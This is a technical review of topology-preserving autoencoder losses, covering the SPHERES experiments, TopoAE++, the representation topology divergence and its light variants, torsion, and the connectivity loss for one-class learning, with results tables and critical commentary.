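Moor and colleagues built a dataset called SPHERES so that they would know the data's true arrangement. It contains ten 100-spheres, each the 100-dimensional surface of a ball in 101 dimensions, with radius 5 and randomly shifted centres. An eleventh sphere of radius 25 surrounds them and holds as many points as the other ten together. A faithful two-dimensional picture should show the small spheres inside the large one.

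The autoencoders had two hidden layers of 32 units in both the encoder and the decoder, and a two-dimensional latent space. The comparison also included PCA, a linear projection; Isomap, which preserves distances measured along the data; and t-SNE and UMAP, which mainly preserve neighbourhoods. For each method with settings to tune, Moor and colleagues tried 20 random combinations, kept the best on held-out data, and repeated the final evaluation five times. The topological autoencoder's settings included λ, between 0.1 and 3, and the batch size, between 16 and 128. The selected batch size on SPHERES was 28.

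The measure that decided which settings were best was KL₀.₁, which compares densities. Distances are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The density at a point x is then

f_σ(x) = Σ_y exp(−dist(x, y)²/σ)

and KL_σ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, between the densities of the inputs and those of the codes. At σ = 0.1, a neighbour's weight falls to about 37% at a third of the largest distance, so the measure describes fairly coarse structure.

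Three other measures compare distances or neighbours. Trustworthiness falls when points that were not neighbours in the data become neighbours among the codes. Continuity falls when neighbours in the data are no longer neighbours among the codes. The distance error is the root mean square difference between the distance matrices of the data and the codes.

| Method | KL₀.₁ (lower is better) | Continuity (higher) | Trustworthiness (higher) | Distance error (lower) | Reconstruction error (lower) |
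|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topological autoencoder | 0.326 | 0.822 | 0.658 | 13.5 | 0.868 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.746 | 0.607 | 0.588 | 13.3 | 0.816 |
| Isomap | 0.420 | 0.790 | 0.676 | 10.4 | – |
| t-SNE | 0.527 | 0.773 | 0.679 | 8.1 | – |
| UMAP | 0.613 | 0.752 | 0.635 | 9.3 | – |
| PCA | 0.651 | 0.747 | 0.626 | 11.8 | 0.961 |

The topological autoencoder has the best density match and continuity of the six methods but the worst distance error. Only its picture shows the small spheres inside the large one. t-SNE cuts the large sphere open and spreads its points around the others. It still has the best trustworthiness and distance error, though it was scored on training data because it cannot place new points. Moor and colleagues conclude that these classical measures fail to detect the structure that matters, and the pictures support that conclusion here because the true arrangement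 of the spheres is known.

The topological autoencoder's lead on KL₀.₁ is weaker evidence than the table suggests. KL₀.₁ was also used to choose the settings for all the tunable methods, so the plain autoencoder was not at an unfair disadvantage, but the score is not an independent test. It also compares only the density around each point, so it would barely change if two small spheres with equal densities exchanged places, much as the diagrams of the relabelled triangle do not change at all.

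The topological term raised the reconstruction error by about 6%. This is a small increase, and a low reconstruction error is a poor guide to the quality of the picture. In *Geometric Autoencoders*, Nazari, Damrich and Hamprecht (2023) trained a plain autoencoder on points from a globe. Its map made North and South America each look larger than Eurasia and Africa combined. Its reconstruction error was still half that of their own, much less distorted map, because the decoder had learned to undo the distortion.

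Moor and colleagues also compared persistence diagrams directly, using samples of 500 points. A Wasserstein distance, which adds up the moves needed to turn one diagram into the other, was 3.73 for the topological autoencoder, 3.99 for the plain one and at least 4.32 for the other methods. The bottleneck distance was nearly the same for the two autoencoders, at 0.152 for the topological one and 0.154 for the plain one. They call this comparison a sanity check, and improvements of 7% and about 1% are too small to treat it as more.

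### Three image data sets

The image experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks were larger, with hidden layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 units, but the latent space again had two dimensions. The table shows how each score changes from the plain autoencoder to the topological one.

| Data set | KL₀.₁ | Continuity | Trustworthiness | Reconstruction error |
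|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.068 → 0.054 | 0.968 → 0.980 | 0.974 → 0.956 | 0.102 → 0.121 |
| MNIST | 0.155 → 0.110 | 0.913 → 0.932 | 0.937 → 0.928 | 0.137 → 0.139 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 → 0.019 | 0.851 → 0.927 | 0.864 → 0.845 | 0.140 → 0.140 |

On all three datasets, the topological term keeps more neighbours together, which raises continuity, but it also brings together some images that are not neighbours, which lowers trustworthiness. Reconstruction error rises noticeably only on Fashion-MNIST, by 18%.

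The topological autoencoder's density scores look less impressive beside those of PCA, which has no settings to tune. PCA scores slightly better on Fashion-MNIST (0.052), almost the same on CIFAR-10 (0.020), and clearly worse on MNIST (0.163).

Moor and colleagues argue from the pictures that their method arranges classes meaningfully rather than just separating them. On CIFAR-10, for instance, every run produced a linear structure that divides the classes into two groups. But nobody knows the true shape of these data sets, so such a structure can't be checked the way the nesting of the spheres can.

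The target itself may also be questionable, because pixel-by-pixel distance is a crude measure of how alike two images are. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can put it far from the original by this measure. A follow-up paper, *Challenging Euclidean Topological Autoencoders* (Moor, Horn and colleagues, 2020), tried distances designed to reflect human perception and found plain pixel distance surprisingly competitive with them.

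### Why the spheres end up nested

The nesting on SPHERES is explained by distances, which are easy to estimate because two random directions in 101 dimensions are almost perpendicular. H0 cannot capture that one sphere encloses another, since the hole inside a 100-sphere is a feature of dimension 100.

The centres of the small spheres are about 10 units from the centre of the large one. Two points on the same small sphere are about 7 apart, and points on different small spheres about 16. A point on the large sphere is about 27 from any point on a small sphere but about 35 from another point on the large sphere. Its nearest neighbours are therefore on the small spheres, and the spanning tree connects it to them. The input-tree term keeps the large sphere's points about 27 units from the small clusters, while the latent-tree term penalises crowding them together, so a ring of outer points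 around the clusters is a natural compromise.

If the topological autoencoder succeeds because it matches distances, a loss that matches distances and ignores topology should succeed too. *Manifold-Matching Autoencoders* (Cheret, Létourneau and colleagues, 2026) tests such a loss, the average of (A^Z_ij − A^X_ij)² over all pairs in the batch, with no spanning tree. Its autoencoder places the small spheres inside the large one and leaves a clear gap between them. In the same test, the topological autoencoder also recovers the nesting, but without the gap, and Cheret and colleagues report that it sometimes fails altogether. Their picture of these results comes from a single run. Over five runs, the correlation between input distances and code distances averaged 0.47 for distance matching, 0.41 for the topological autoencoder and −0.03 for the plain autoencoder.

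Cheret and colleagues also replace the input distances with distances in a PCA projection. With two components the nesting disappears. It returns gradually as they add more, and about 80 components give the same picture as the full data. Faithful distances are thus enough to produce the result for which topological losses were best known.

### Results on fifteen data sets

The same paper contains the broadest later evaluation of the topological autoencoder. Cheret and colleagues trained nine kinds of autoencoder on fifteen data sets: five synthetic shapes, eight image collections and two sets of gene-activity measurements from single cells. All nine had the same layers and a two-dimensional latent space. They chose the settings by KL₀.₁ on held-out data, as in the original study. Each final score averages five runs, and the table gives mean ranks from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

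| Measure | Plain autoencoder | Topological autoencoder | Distance matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness × continuity | 5.20 | 2.80 | 4.53 |
| Correlation of distances | 7.33 | 3.73 | 2.60 |
| KL₀.₁ | 7.60 | 5.20 | 2.13 |
| Distance between H0 diagrams | 3.87 | 5.80 | 5.27 |
| Distance between H1 diagrams | 3.67 | 6.73 | 4.73 |

The topological autoencoder is the best of the nine at preserving neighbourhoods. The original results support this if trustworthiness and continuity are combined. Moor and colleagues list the two separately, and their method often loses on trustworthiness. But when the two scores are multiplied, it has the highest product on both SPHERES (0.54) and CIFAR-10 (0.78).

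The plain autoencoder has a better mean rank on persistence diagrams than the topological autoencoder. For H0, the differences among the nine methods are not statistically significant (p = 0.21). On the nested spheres, every method's H0 distance lies between 173 and 181, probably because 500 codes in a plane are much closer to their neighbours than 500 points in 101 dimensions can be. For H1, the methods differ significantly, and the topological autoencoder ranks seventh of nine. A loss based on H0 evidently does not also preserve loops.

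Two features of the study may have put the topological autoencoder at a disadvantage. Cheret and colleagues capped its batches at 64 on the large image sets to save time, and they tried six variants of their own method, distance matching. When they fixed a single variant for all data sets, distance matching still had the best average rank. Its lead on the correlation of distances is partly due to its loss, which optimises almost the same quantity. Its lead on density does not hold under the stricter check.

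Smaller tests have given mixed results. *Mapper* summarises a data set as a graph by cutting it into overlapping slices, using a function to decide where to cut. *Using topological autoencoders as a filtering function for global and local topology* (2020) used the codes of a topological autoencoder as this function on nested spheres. The resulting graphs separated the spheres more reliably than graphs based on t-SNE, though t-SNE came close.

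Loops were harder to reproduce. *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks* (2025) tested whether autoencoders can reproduce loops with torsion, a kind of twist in which a cycle becomes a boundary only when taken several times over. On a double loop, three runs of the topological autoencoder reproduced the torsion, but they were not the three with the lowest topological loss. On a triple loop, no run recovered the structure. An autoencoder whose loss includes H1 also failed on the triple loop, so the topological autoencoder's restriction to H0 cannot fully explain its failure there.

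### When preserving topology is the wrong aim

Moor and colleagues warn that their loss may conflict with classification. A classifier needs to separate its classes, and the easiest way may be to remove topological structure that the loss would preserve. They suggest preserving only the scales that do not hinder the separation, but leave this to future work.

Suppose a classifier has to tell the large sphere from the small ones inside it in the nested-spheres data. If the representation preserves the nesting, the decision boundary must be a closed curve around the inner clusters. An encoder that is free to tear the large sphere open can move its points to one side, so that a straight line separates the classes. Cheret and colleagues use this example to restrict their own distance-matching loss to visualisation and dimensionality reduction, where the latent space is meant to map the data.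 The best evidence for the topological autoencoder comes from the same setting, with two latent dimensions and no labels.

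## Losses that also preserve loops

The topological autoencoder compares only spanning trees, so it can lay out a ring of data as a line without penalty. Two later families of losses also compare loops. One applies the distance matching of Moor and colleagues to more pairs of points. The other measures how much two point clouds differ in what is connected at each scale.

### What zero loss guarantees for components

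Moor and colleagues left open whether zero loss guarantees identical H0 diagrams, and the proof by Clémot and colleagues is short. Combine the edges of the two spanning trees into one graph K, and give each edge two lengths, the distance between the inputs and the distance between the codes. K contains the input tree, so Kruskal's algorithm run on K with the input lengths finds that tree and with it the H0 diagram of the inputs. Run with the code lengths, it finds the diagram of the codes. The two diagrams therefore come from one graph whose edges have changed length, and a stability theorem of Skraba and Turner limits how far apart they can be:

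W₂(D_X, D_Z)² ≤ Σ over K of (A^X_ij − A^Z_ij)² ≤ 2(L_X→Z + L_Z→X)

W₂ is a Wasserstein distance based on squared moves, and the factor 2 cancels the ½ in each term of the loss. If the loss is zero, every edge of K has the same length in both spaces. The diagrams then agree, and so do the trees if no two distances tie. In practice the loss never quite reaches zero, but by the bound, a small loss still means a small difference in H0. The converse fails because the triangle with two swapped corners has identical diagrams but a positive loss.

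### A folded hexagon

The obvious way to include loops is to add the edges at which loops are born and die to the two sets of tree edges. Clémot and colleagues show that the resulting loss can be zero even when the H1 diagrams differ. In their example, the codes form a slightly deformed hexagon in the plane, with sides of length 1. The data form the same hexagon, but with corner 4 folded out of the plane by 60° about the line through corners 3 and 5, which brings it closer to corners 2 and 6.

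| Edge | Data (folded) | Codes (flat) |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the six sides | 1 | 1 |
| 2–6 | 1.732 | 1.732 |
| 3–6 | 1.819 | 1.819 |
| 2–4 | 1.684 | 1.823 |
| 4–6 | 1.465 | 1.623 |

In the data, the loop dies when edge 2–6 enters at 1.732 and completes triangle 2–4–6. Among the codes, edge 2–4 is too long for the triangle to be complete at that scale, and the loop survives until edge 3–6 enters at 1.819. The loss compares only the sides, edge 2–6 and edge 3–6, each of which has the same length in both clouds, so the loss is zero. The error is small, since both clouds have one loop and its lifetime changes only from 0.73 in the data to 0.82 among the codes. But this example rules out a theorem like the one for H0.

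### Matching the triangles that fill a loop

The loss in TopoAE++, the method of Clémot and colleagues, also preserves the triangles that fill each loop in the data. To find them, the program starts with the triangle that completes the filling and takes the longest edge of its rim. If that edge is already paired with an earlier triangle, the program adds that triangle and any others already combined with it, which cancels the edge. It repeats this until the longest edge left on the rim is the one that created the loop. In the folded hexagon, it starts with 2–4–6 and adds 1–2–6, 2–3–4 and 4–5–6, which leaves the six sides as the rim.

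Clémot and colleagues call such a set of triangles a cascade, and their loss the cascade distortion:

L_CD = Σ over C(X) of (A^X_ij − A^Z_ij)² + Σ over π(Z) of (A^Z_ij − A^X_ij)²

C(X) contains the spanning tree of the data and every edge of every cascade. π(Z) contains only the edges between codes that mark the death of a component or the birth or death of a loop. The first sum preserves the shape of each loop and its filling, and the second discourages loops that exist only among the codes. For the folded hexagon, the changes in edges 2–4 and 4–6 now contribute to the loss, which is about 0.04. With H0 alone, the formula reduces to the original loss.

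When this loss is zero, the triangles that fill a loop in the data have the same edge lengths among the codes, so the same cycle of points fills no later among the codes than in the data. This is only half of what equal diagrams require. Clémot and colleagues have neither a proof that zero cascade distortion makes the H1 diagrams equal nor a counterexample.

### Computing loops quickly in the plane

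The diagram of the data needs computing only once, but the diagram of the codes must be recomputed at every step because the codes change. TopoAE++ is built for two-dimensional codes, so Clémot and colleagues compute their diagram with an algorithm that uses plane geometry instead of the usual matrix reduction.

The algorithm first joins two points whenever no third point is closer to both of them than they are to each other. The resulting graph contains the spanning tree, and each remaining edge creates one loop with a positive lifetime. The graph divides the plane into polygons, one for each loop. The algorithm then cuts each polygon into triangles so that the longest edge is as short as possible, and the length of that edge is a death time. For the regular hexagon, the graph consists of the six sides. Cutting along three short diagonals gives a longest edge of √3, while any cut that uses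 a long diagonal gives 2, so the algorithm correctly finds that the loop dies at √3. Finally, it matches births with deaths, which matters when one loop lies inside another.

On uniformly scattered points, the new algorithm's running time grows almost linearly with the number of points, while the running time of Ripser, the standard program for this task, grows roughly with the square. The new algorithm was also about 100 times faster than the best earlier method designed for low-dimensional points.

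### How well TopoAE++ preserves loops

Clémot and colleagues tested TopoAE++ on three data sets, each with one prominent loop: 72 photographs of a rubber duck on a turntable, 138 frames of a person running, and simulated gene activity in 243 cells at different stages of the cell cycle. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the H1 diagrams of the data and the codes. Lower values are better, and values are comparable only within a row.

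| Data | Topological autoencoder | Same, plus H1 diagram distance | Loop edges only | TopoAE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | 7.5 | 0.091 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| Running | 1,200 | 9.4 | 30 | 12 |
| Cell cycle | 1,800 | 640 | 1,300 | 860 |

The cascades cut the error by 48% on average compared with the version that adds only the loop edges. TopoAE++ took 2.4, 3.4 and 6.0 seconds on the three data sets, while the simpler loss with Ripser took 5.9, 15 and 26 seconds. The speedup comes entirely from the planar algorithm, because the simpler loss is as fast as TopoAE++ when it uses the same algorithm.

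Adding the distance between H1 diagrams directly to the loss gives the best score on two of the three data sets, as expected, because the score is that same distance. But the pictures are worse. On a twisted ellipse in three dimensions, this method produced a loop with the right birth and death from the wrong points, and the ellipse crossed itself in the representation. TopoAE++ laid the ellipse out without a crossing. A diagram does not record which points form a loop, so a low diagram distance is weak evidence that a representation has kept the loops of its data.

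The comparison is harsher on the original topological autoencoder than it looks, because Clémot and colleagues computed its loss on the whole data set. This removes the protection that random mini-batches give against cutting a ring. They also ran each autoencoder ten times and kept the run with the lowest H1 distance, so the reported results are best cases. They recommend such restarts because poor local minima are common.

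Keeping a loop can distort other distances. The ring of duck photographs is folded in pixel space because front and back views have similar outlines. Unfolding it raised the error in pairwise distances to 19, compared with 8.2 for the topological autoencoder. Some data do not fit in the plane at all. If five points in space are all joined to each other, some of the lines must cross in any drawing in the plane, and each crossing creates new short loops. Memory also limits the first computation on the data. Ripser ran out at about 50,000 points on a machine with 64 gigabytes.

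### The representation topology divergence

Trofimov and colleagues took another route in *Learning Topology-Preserving Data Representations* (2023). Their loss is the representation topology divergence, or RTD, which Barannikov and colleagues had introduced in 2021 to compare networks. It requires two clouds of equal size in which each point has a known partner, as every input has its code. The clouds may have different dimensions, because only distances enter the calculation:

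1. Compute the matrix w of distances between inputs and the matrix w̃ of distances between codes. Divide each by its 0.9-quantile, the value that 90% of its entries do not exceed, so that overall size does not count.
2. Form the matrix min(w, w̃), which takes the smaller of the two distances for every pair. At each scale, its Vietoris–Rips complex joins every pair that either cloud joins.
3. Build an auxiliary distance matrix on two copies of the points and one extra point, arranged so that its persistent homology records only the differences between the complex of w and that of min(w, w̃).
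4. Add up the lengths of its one-dimensional bars. Repeat with w̃ in place of w, and add or average the two results.

A one-dimensional bar can arise when two groups of points are connected under min(w, w̃) but still separate under w, or when a loop exists under min(w, w̃) but not under w. RTD therefore compares both components and loops, and because points are paired across the two representations, it also checks that the same points form them.

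If the data are the regular hexagon and the six codes lie at 0 to 5 on a line, without rescaling, every distance in the hexagon is at most the corresponding distance on the line, so min(w, w̃) is the hexagon's distance matrix. Comparing the hexagon's matrix with this minimum therefore gives zero. When the line's matrix is compared with it, the components agree, but the line lacks the loop that the hexagon has from scale 1 to √3, which gives one bar of length 0.73.

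Each end of a bar is one entry of the auxiliary matrix, so it comes from a distance in w, a distance in w̃, or the smaller of the two. The gradient reaches a code distance only if the entry uses that distance. In the example, both ends of the bar are distances in the data, which training cannot change. RTD detects the missing loop, but the bar's gradient is zero, so the loss does not pull the ends of the line together. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (Wang and Hu, 2026) mentions two remedies that Trofimov and colleagues proposed: a "min-bypass" trick in the gradient calculation, and a second version of RTD that uses the larger distance of each pair to give richer gradients.

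If RTD is zero in every dimension, both clouds have the same persistent homology as min(w, w̃), and so the same diagrams. In practice, Trofimov and colleagues used only dimension 1, which misses a difference between the folded and flat hexagons. Without rescaling, min(w, w̃) is the folded hexagon's matrix. The flat hexagon has the same components and the same loop, but the loop lasts longer, and this difference appears only in dimension 2 of RTD. The dimension-1 loss is therefore zero in both directions although the H1 diagrams differ, as with the simple extension of the topological autoencoder.

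### RTD-Lite and the symmetric version

Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, drop the loops and keep the components, which reduces the calculation to a difference between the total lengths of two spanning trees:

RTD-Lite(w, w̃) = MST(w) − MST(min(w, w̃))

Suppose the data lie at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 on a line, and the encoder closes the gap by placing the codes at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The data's tree has length 10 and the tree of min(w, w̃) has length 5, so the result is 10 − 5 = 5. This is the length of a single bar from 1 to 6, the range of scales over which the data form two groups and the codes form one. In the other direction, the calculation starts from the codes' tree and gives 5 − 5 = 0. The running time is proportional to the square of the number of points, but for the hexagon and the line both trees have length 5, so RTD-Lite is zero.

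Wang and Hu remove the dependence on direction by comparing min(w, w̃) with max(w, w̃), the matrix of larger distances. Their symmetric divergence, SRTD, needs one barcode instead of two. Its light version is MST(max(w, w̃)) − MST(min(w, w̃)), which equals 5 for the example in either order. They trained autoencoders with 16-dimensional codes on Fashion-MNIST, using each divergence between inputs and codes as the added loss. Triplet accuracy is the share of point triples whose three distances keep their order.

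| Added loss | Correlation of distances | Triplet accuracy | Distance between H0 diagrams | RTD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 0.847 | 308 | 6.43 | – |
| RTD | 0.954 | 0.907 | 98 | 1.28 | 7,209 s |
| SRTD | 0.957 | 0.910 | 94 | 1.29 | 3,494 s |
| RTD-Lite | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90 | 1.38 | 1,498 s |
| SRTD-lite | 0.941 | 0.897 | 91 | 1.42 | 1,183 s |

All four losses improve greatly on the plain autoencoder. SRTD matches RTD in half the time, and RTD-Lite is nearly five times faster than RTD but slightly less accurate. On COIL-20, photographs of twenty objects on a turntable, training with RTD-Lite gave a lower RTD than training with RTD itself (0.99 against 1.28), though the spread between runs is large enough to explain the gap. So a loss can achieve most of the measured benefit without computing loops. However, none of these measures isolates loops, and the light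 versions should do worst on a measure that did.

When Tulchinskii and colleagues compared one cluster of 300 points with versions of it split into 2 to 12 clusters around a large circle, the full RTD rose with the number of clusters, but RTD-Lite fell. They explain that many clusters around a circle begin to resemble a single cluster again. Wang and Hu call RTD-Lite's fall anomalous and report that SRTD-lite rises as expected. Their objection is reasonable for a training loss, because RTD-Lite would penalise an encoder less for breaking a cluster into twelve pieces than into two.

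### A one-to-one encoder

Matching diagrams does not ensure that different inputs receive different codes. For example, an encoder that doubles every angle on a circle sends seven evenly spaced points to the same seven positions in a different order, so the diagrams are identical in every dimension. Yet the encoder wraps the circle around itself twice and gives any two opposite points on the circle the same code. Losses that keep track of partners would detect the reordering, because neighbours move apart. But these losses also constrain only the sampled points, so an encoder can preserve every distance in the sample and still make the curve between the points cross itself.

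Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Suarez Cardona and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Topological Data-Structure Preservation under Autoencoder Compression due to Latent Space Regularization*, constrain the network between the data points and use no persistent homology. Their loss concerns the round trip from a code to its decoded input and back, g(h(z)). The Jacobian of this map is the matrix of its partial derivatives, which describes how the result moves when z moves slightly. The added term asks this matrix to be the identity I at a fixed grid of points p in the latent space:

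L_reg = Σ_p ‖I − J_{g∘h}(p)‖²

If the Jacobian is the identity everywhere and the round trip returns one code to itself, then the round trip returns every code to itself. No two codes can then decode to the same input, and the encoder is one-to-one on everything the decoder can produce. The grid consists of Gauss–Legendre nodes, a classical choice for numerical integration. With n + 1 nodes along each axis, they integrate polynomials exactly up to degree 2n + 1 in each variable, so a fairly small grid can represent the whole latent space.

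The theorem requires that the total loss tend to zero as the grid becomes finer, that the network's weights converge, and that the decoder's output contain the entire surface from which the data come. The last condition is the hardest, because with a finite training set, one can check only that the output passes through the training points. It is also impossible to meet when the latent space has too few dimensions. For instance, no continuous one-to-one map takes a 100-sphere into a plane, so the theorem could never apply to the nested spheres of the SPHERES experiment. The grid also grows quickly with dimension. With 22 nodes per axis, it has 484 points in two dimensions and about 27 trillion in ten, and Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues train on random subsets of it.

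Their clearest result comes from a circle placed in 15 dimensions by a random linear map, with only three training points. The regularised network mapped the whole circle to a closed curve without crossings, while plain, convolutional, variational and contractive autoencoders mostly produced crossings or overlaps. A loss based on persistent homology would have had no loop to preserve, since three points never form one. The regularised network was also the only one to preserve a torus from 50 training points. The baselines did not include a topological loss, so these tests do not show which approach preserves loops better when data are plentiful.

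On Fashion-MNIST, the regularised networks reconstructed clean images no better than the alternatives, and often worse. The best variant outperformed the others once the images contained enough random noise. But it first fits a smooth polynomial to every image, which removes some of the noise before the encoder receives it.

### Torsion

Persistent homology also misses some structure because of the coefficients it uses, including torsion, the twist that autoencoders had trouble reproducing. For example, the single edge of a Möbius strip runs around the strip twice. If a disc is glued along that edge, the central loop traversed twice becomes a boundary, but the loop traversed once does not.

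Most software computes homology modulo a prime, usually 2. Modulo 2, twice any loop is zero, so the central loop looks like an ordinary loop. Modulo 3, one can divide by 2, so the central loop counts as a boundary and disappears. Detecting the twist requires comparing the two diagrams or computing with integers. A loss built on diagrams modulo 2 therefore cannot distinguish a twisted loop from a plain one.

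Torsion is also fragile, and changes that barely affect a reconstruction loss can alter or remove it. In *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks*, slightly moving ten points in a 600-point cloud that winds around three times removed the torsion. In another test, a little noise turned threefold torsion into twofold torsion, with a mean squared error of only 0.0008.

The same study compares the RTD autoencoder with the topological autoencoder. On a cloud that winds around twice, 25 of 40 RTD runs reproduced the torsion, far more than with the topological autoencoder, and the best reconstruction error was 0.00007, compared with 0.001 for the topological autoencoder. The RTD runs also used a different learning-rate schedule, which could account for part of both gains. The RTD autoencoder had no such advantage on the triple loop or on random clouds with torsion, which made up about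 2% of those generated. In 10 dimensions, each method reproduced the torsion in 2 of 18 cases. In 13 dimensions, the topological autoencoder did so in 4 of 23 cases and the RTD autoencoder in 3.

These counts are for the decoder's output. The study describes RTD as comparing inputs with outputs, whereas Wang and Hu compare inputs with codes. For the random clouds, none of the codes had torsion, even when the reconstruction did, because the decoder had restored it.

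## The connectivity loss: evenly spaced latent codes

In the connectivity loss, the designer picks one distance η, and training pushes every H0 death time among the codes towards it, regardless of the distances between inputs. Hofer, Kwitt and colleagues (2019), in *Connectivity-Optimized Representation Learning via Persistent Homology*, added this loss to an autoencoder so that they could recognise members of a class simply by counting neighbours within η.

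### One spacing for every input

For a mini-batch S of b codes, the loss is

L_η(S) = Σ |η − ε|, summed over the b − 1 death times ε of S

The loss is zero when every edge of the minimum spanning tree has length η, and it is differentiable for the same reason as the other H0 losses.

Suppose a batch contains two codes, (0, 0) and (3, 4), and η = 2. The codes are 5 apart, so the loss is 3. The gradient with respect to the second code is the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which points away from the first code. Moving the second code one unit in the opposite direction takes it to (2.4, 3.2), which is 4 from the first code, and the loss falls to 2. If the codes were less than 2 apart, the gradient would change sign and gradient descent would move them apart. The gradient has the same magnitude at any distance, whereas in the topological autoencoder it grows with the mismatch.

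Like any loss that uses only H0 diagrams, this one does not distinguish a ring from a line. With η = 1, two groups of codes at 0, 1, 2 and 8, 9, 10 have a loss of 5, all of it from the gap of 6 between the groups. The connectivity loss therefore pushes the groups together during training, even if they are different kinds of data. Only the reconstruction loss counteracts this. Hofer and colleagues describe the reconstruction loss as controlling what the codes record and the connectivity loss as controlling how they are arranged.

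In a small demonstration, a network trained with only the connectivity loss on 1,500 points from three Gaussian clusters in the plane gradually spread the clusters into one fairly even arrangement. With η = 2 and batches of 50, the average death time ended slightly below 2, but the gap between the smallest and largest death times stayed wide.

### The densification theorem

Training controls batches of b codes, but a user may later store more than b codes from one class. For a larger set of m codes, Hofer and colleagues prove that if all death times lie between α and β in every batch of b codes from the set, then each code has at least m − b + 1 others at a distance between α and β. With b = 100 and m = 120, each code has at least 21 such neighbours.

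If some code had only 20 neighbours within β, the remaining 99 codes would all be more than β away from it. Those 99 codes and the first code would form a batch of 100 in which the first code could join the others only at a scale above β, which contradicts the premise.

The result depends on every batch of 100 codes meeting the premise, and there are about 3 × 10²² ways to choose 100 codes from 120. Hofer and colleagues suggest estimating α and β from the batches of the last training epoch, but with 50,000 training images and batches of 100 there are only 500 of those. Random batches can easily miss a violation. If a code has just three neighbours within β instead of 21, a random batch that contains the code will leave out all three only about once in 240 times, so nearly every batch would meet the premise. In *Topologically Densified Distributions* (2020), a follow-up on classifiers, Hofer,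 Graf and colleagues replaced the premise with a probability that a random batch is connected.

The premise also becomes extreme as the set grows. If it held for all 50,000 training codes, every code would have at least 49,901 others within β of it.

### How dimension limits the spacing

The shortest distance in any batch is one of its death times, so the premise also implies that every pair of codes is at least α apart. The guaranteed neighbours of a code must therefore lie at distances between α and β from it and at least α from one another. In the plane, with Euclidean distance and α = β, at most six neighbours can fit, at the corners of a regular hexagon around the code, so guaranteeing 21 requires β to be larger than α.

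A volume argument gives a general limit. Balls of radius α/2 around the neighbours cannot overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius β + α/2. For a set of 2b − 1 codes, the theorem guarantees b neighbours, so in n dimensions the premise requires

b ≤ (2β/α + 1)ⁿ − 1

In the plane demonstration, where b = 50, β must therefore be at least three times α. Hofer and colleagues give this as the reason for the wide range of death times they observed there. In ten dimensions, the right side is already 59,048 when α = β, so the bound does not restrict a batch of 100.

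Even spacing is easier to achieve in more dimensions, but it is also less informative, because random points in a very high-dimensional space tend to be at similar distances from one another. Hofer and colleagues found that with 160 latent dimensions, the connectivity loss was small even before training, so there was little for it to change.

They therefore divided the 160 dimensions into 16 branches of ten. Each branch has its own part of the final linear layer and its own connectivity loss, and the training objective sums the 16 losses. The full code keeps enough dimensions to describe an image, while each loss operates in a space small enough that even spacing is not automatic.

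### One encoder for many one-class problems

In one-class learning, a program receives examples of a single class and must judge whether a new input belongs to it. Hofer and colleagues first trained the autoencoder on an unlabelled auxiliary data set, with η = 2, λ = 20, batches of 100 and distances measured as the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. They then froze the encoder. To model a class, the program only stores the codes of 120 example images. A new image with code z* receives the score

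s = Σ over branches j of the number of stored codes zᵢ with ‖z*ʲ − zᵢʲ‖ ≤ η

where zʲ is the part of a code that belongs to branch j. The score can be anything from 0 to 16 × 120 = 1,920. No further training takes place, so the same encoder serves any number of classes and data sets.

The experiments report the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a random member of the class scores higher than a random outsider. Guessing gives 0.5. The main competitor was ADT, a method by Golan and El-Yaniv that trains a new classifier for each class. The classifier learns to recognise which of 72 geometric transformations, such as rotations, was applied to an image. An image counts as a member if the classifier recognises its transformations confidently. CIFAR-20 in the table is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones.

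| Test data | ADT, all images | ADT, 1,000 per class | ADT, 120 per class | Connectivity loss, 120 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | – | – | 0.75 | 0.79 |

With 120 images per class, the connectivity method leads ADT by 4 to 7 points. It is still slightly ahead with 1,000, but ADT is clearly better with all the images. On CIFAR-10, the connectivity method also beats the older methods in the comparison, none of which exceeds 0.65 even with all the images.

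The shared encoder saves a lot of computation. Hofer and colleagues estimate that covering the 1,000 classes of ImageNet with ADT would take 1,000 separate networks and about 75 hours on one graphics card. Their method reached 0.72 on ImageNet with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. It scored almost the same on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and they interpret this as a sign that the method scales well to more varied outsiders. This interpretation is generous, because the AUC of one class against all others is the average of its AUCs against each of the others, so adding classes does not in itself make the task harder.

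### What the loss contributed

Hofer and colleagues chose 120 images, slightly more than the batch size, so that the densification theorem would apply. But the theorem cannot explain why class members score higher than outsiders. The training batches mix images of all classes. If the theorem's premise held for such mixtures, any test image added to the 120 stored ones would have at least 22 of the stored codes within β of its own in every branch, whether or not it belonged to the class. Members score higher only if the encoder also gives similar images nearby codes, which the theorem does not guarantee. The score also counts neighbours within η, while the theorem guarantees them only within β, which is usually larger.

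The comparison with ADT does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the connectivity method also has an encoder pretrained on 50,000 other images, whereas ADT trains from scratch on 120. Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, tested a pretrained encoder without any topological loss. They used a standard network trained on ImageNet and scored each test image by its distance to the nearest stored codes. With all the training images, their AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.925, compared with 0.860 for the geometric-transformation method. Their method still worked well with 10 images per class, while the geometric-transformation method deteriorated quickly as the number of images fell. This shows that pretraining and neighbour distances are enough to produce a large advantage when examples are scarce. However, their encoder was trained on over a million labelled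 images, so a small unlabelled autoencoder might not do as well without the connectivity loss.

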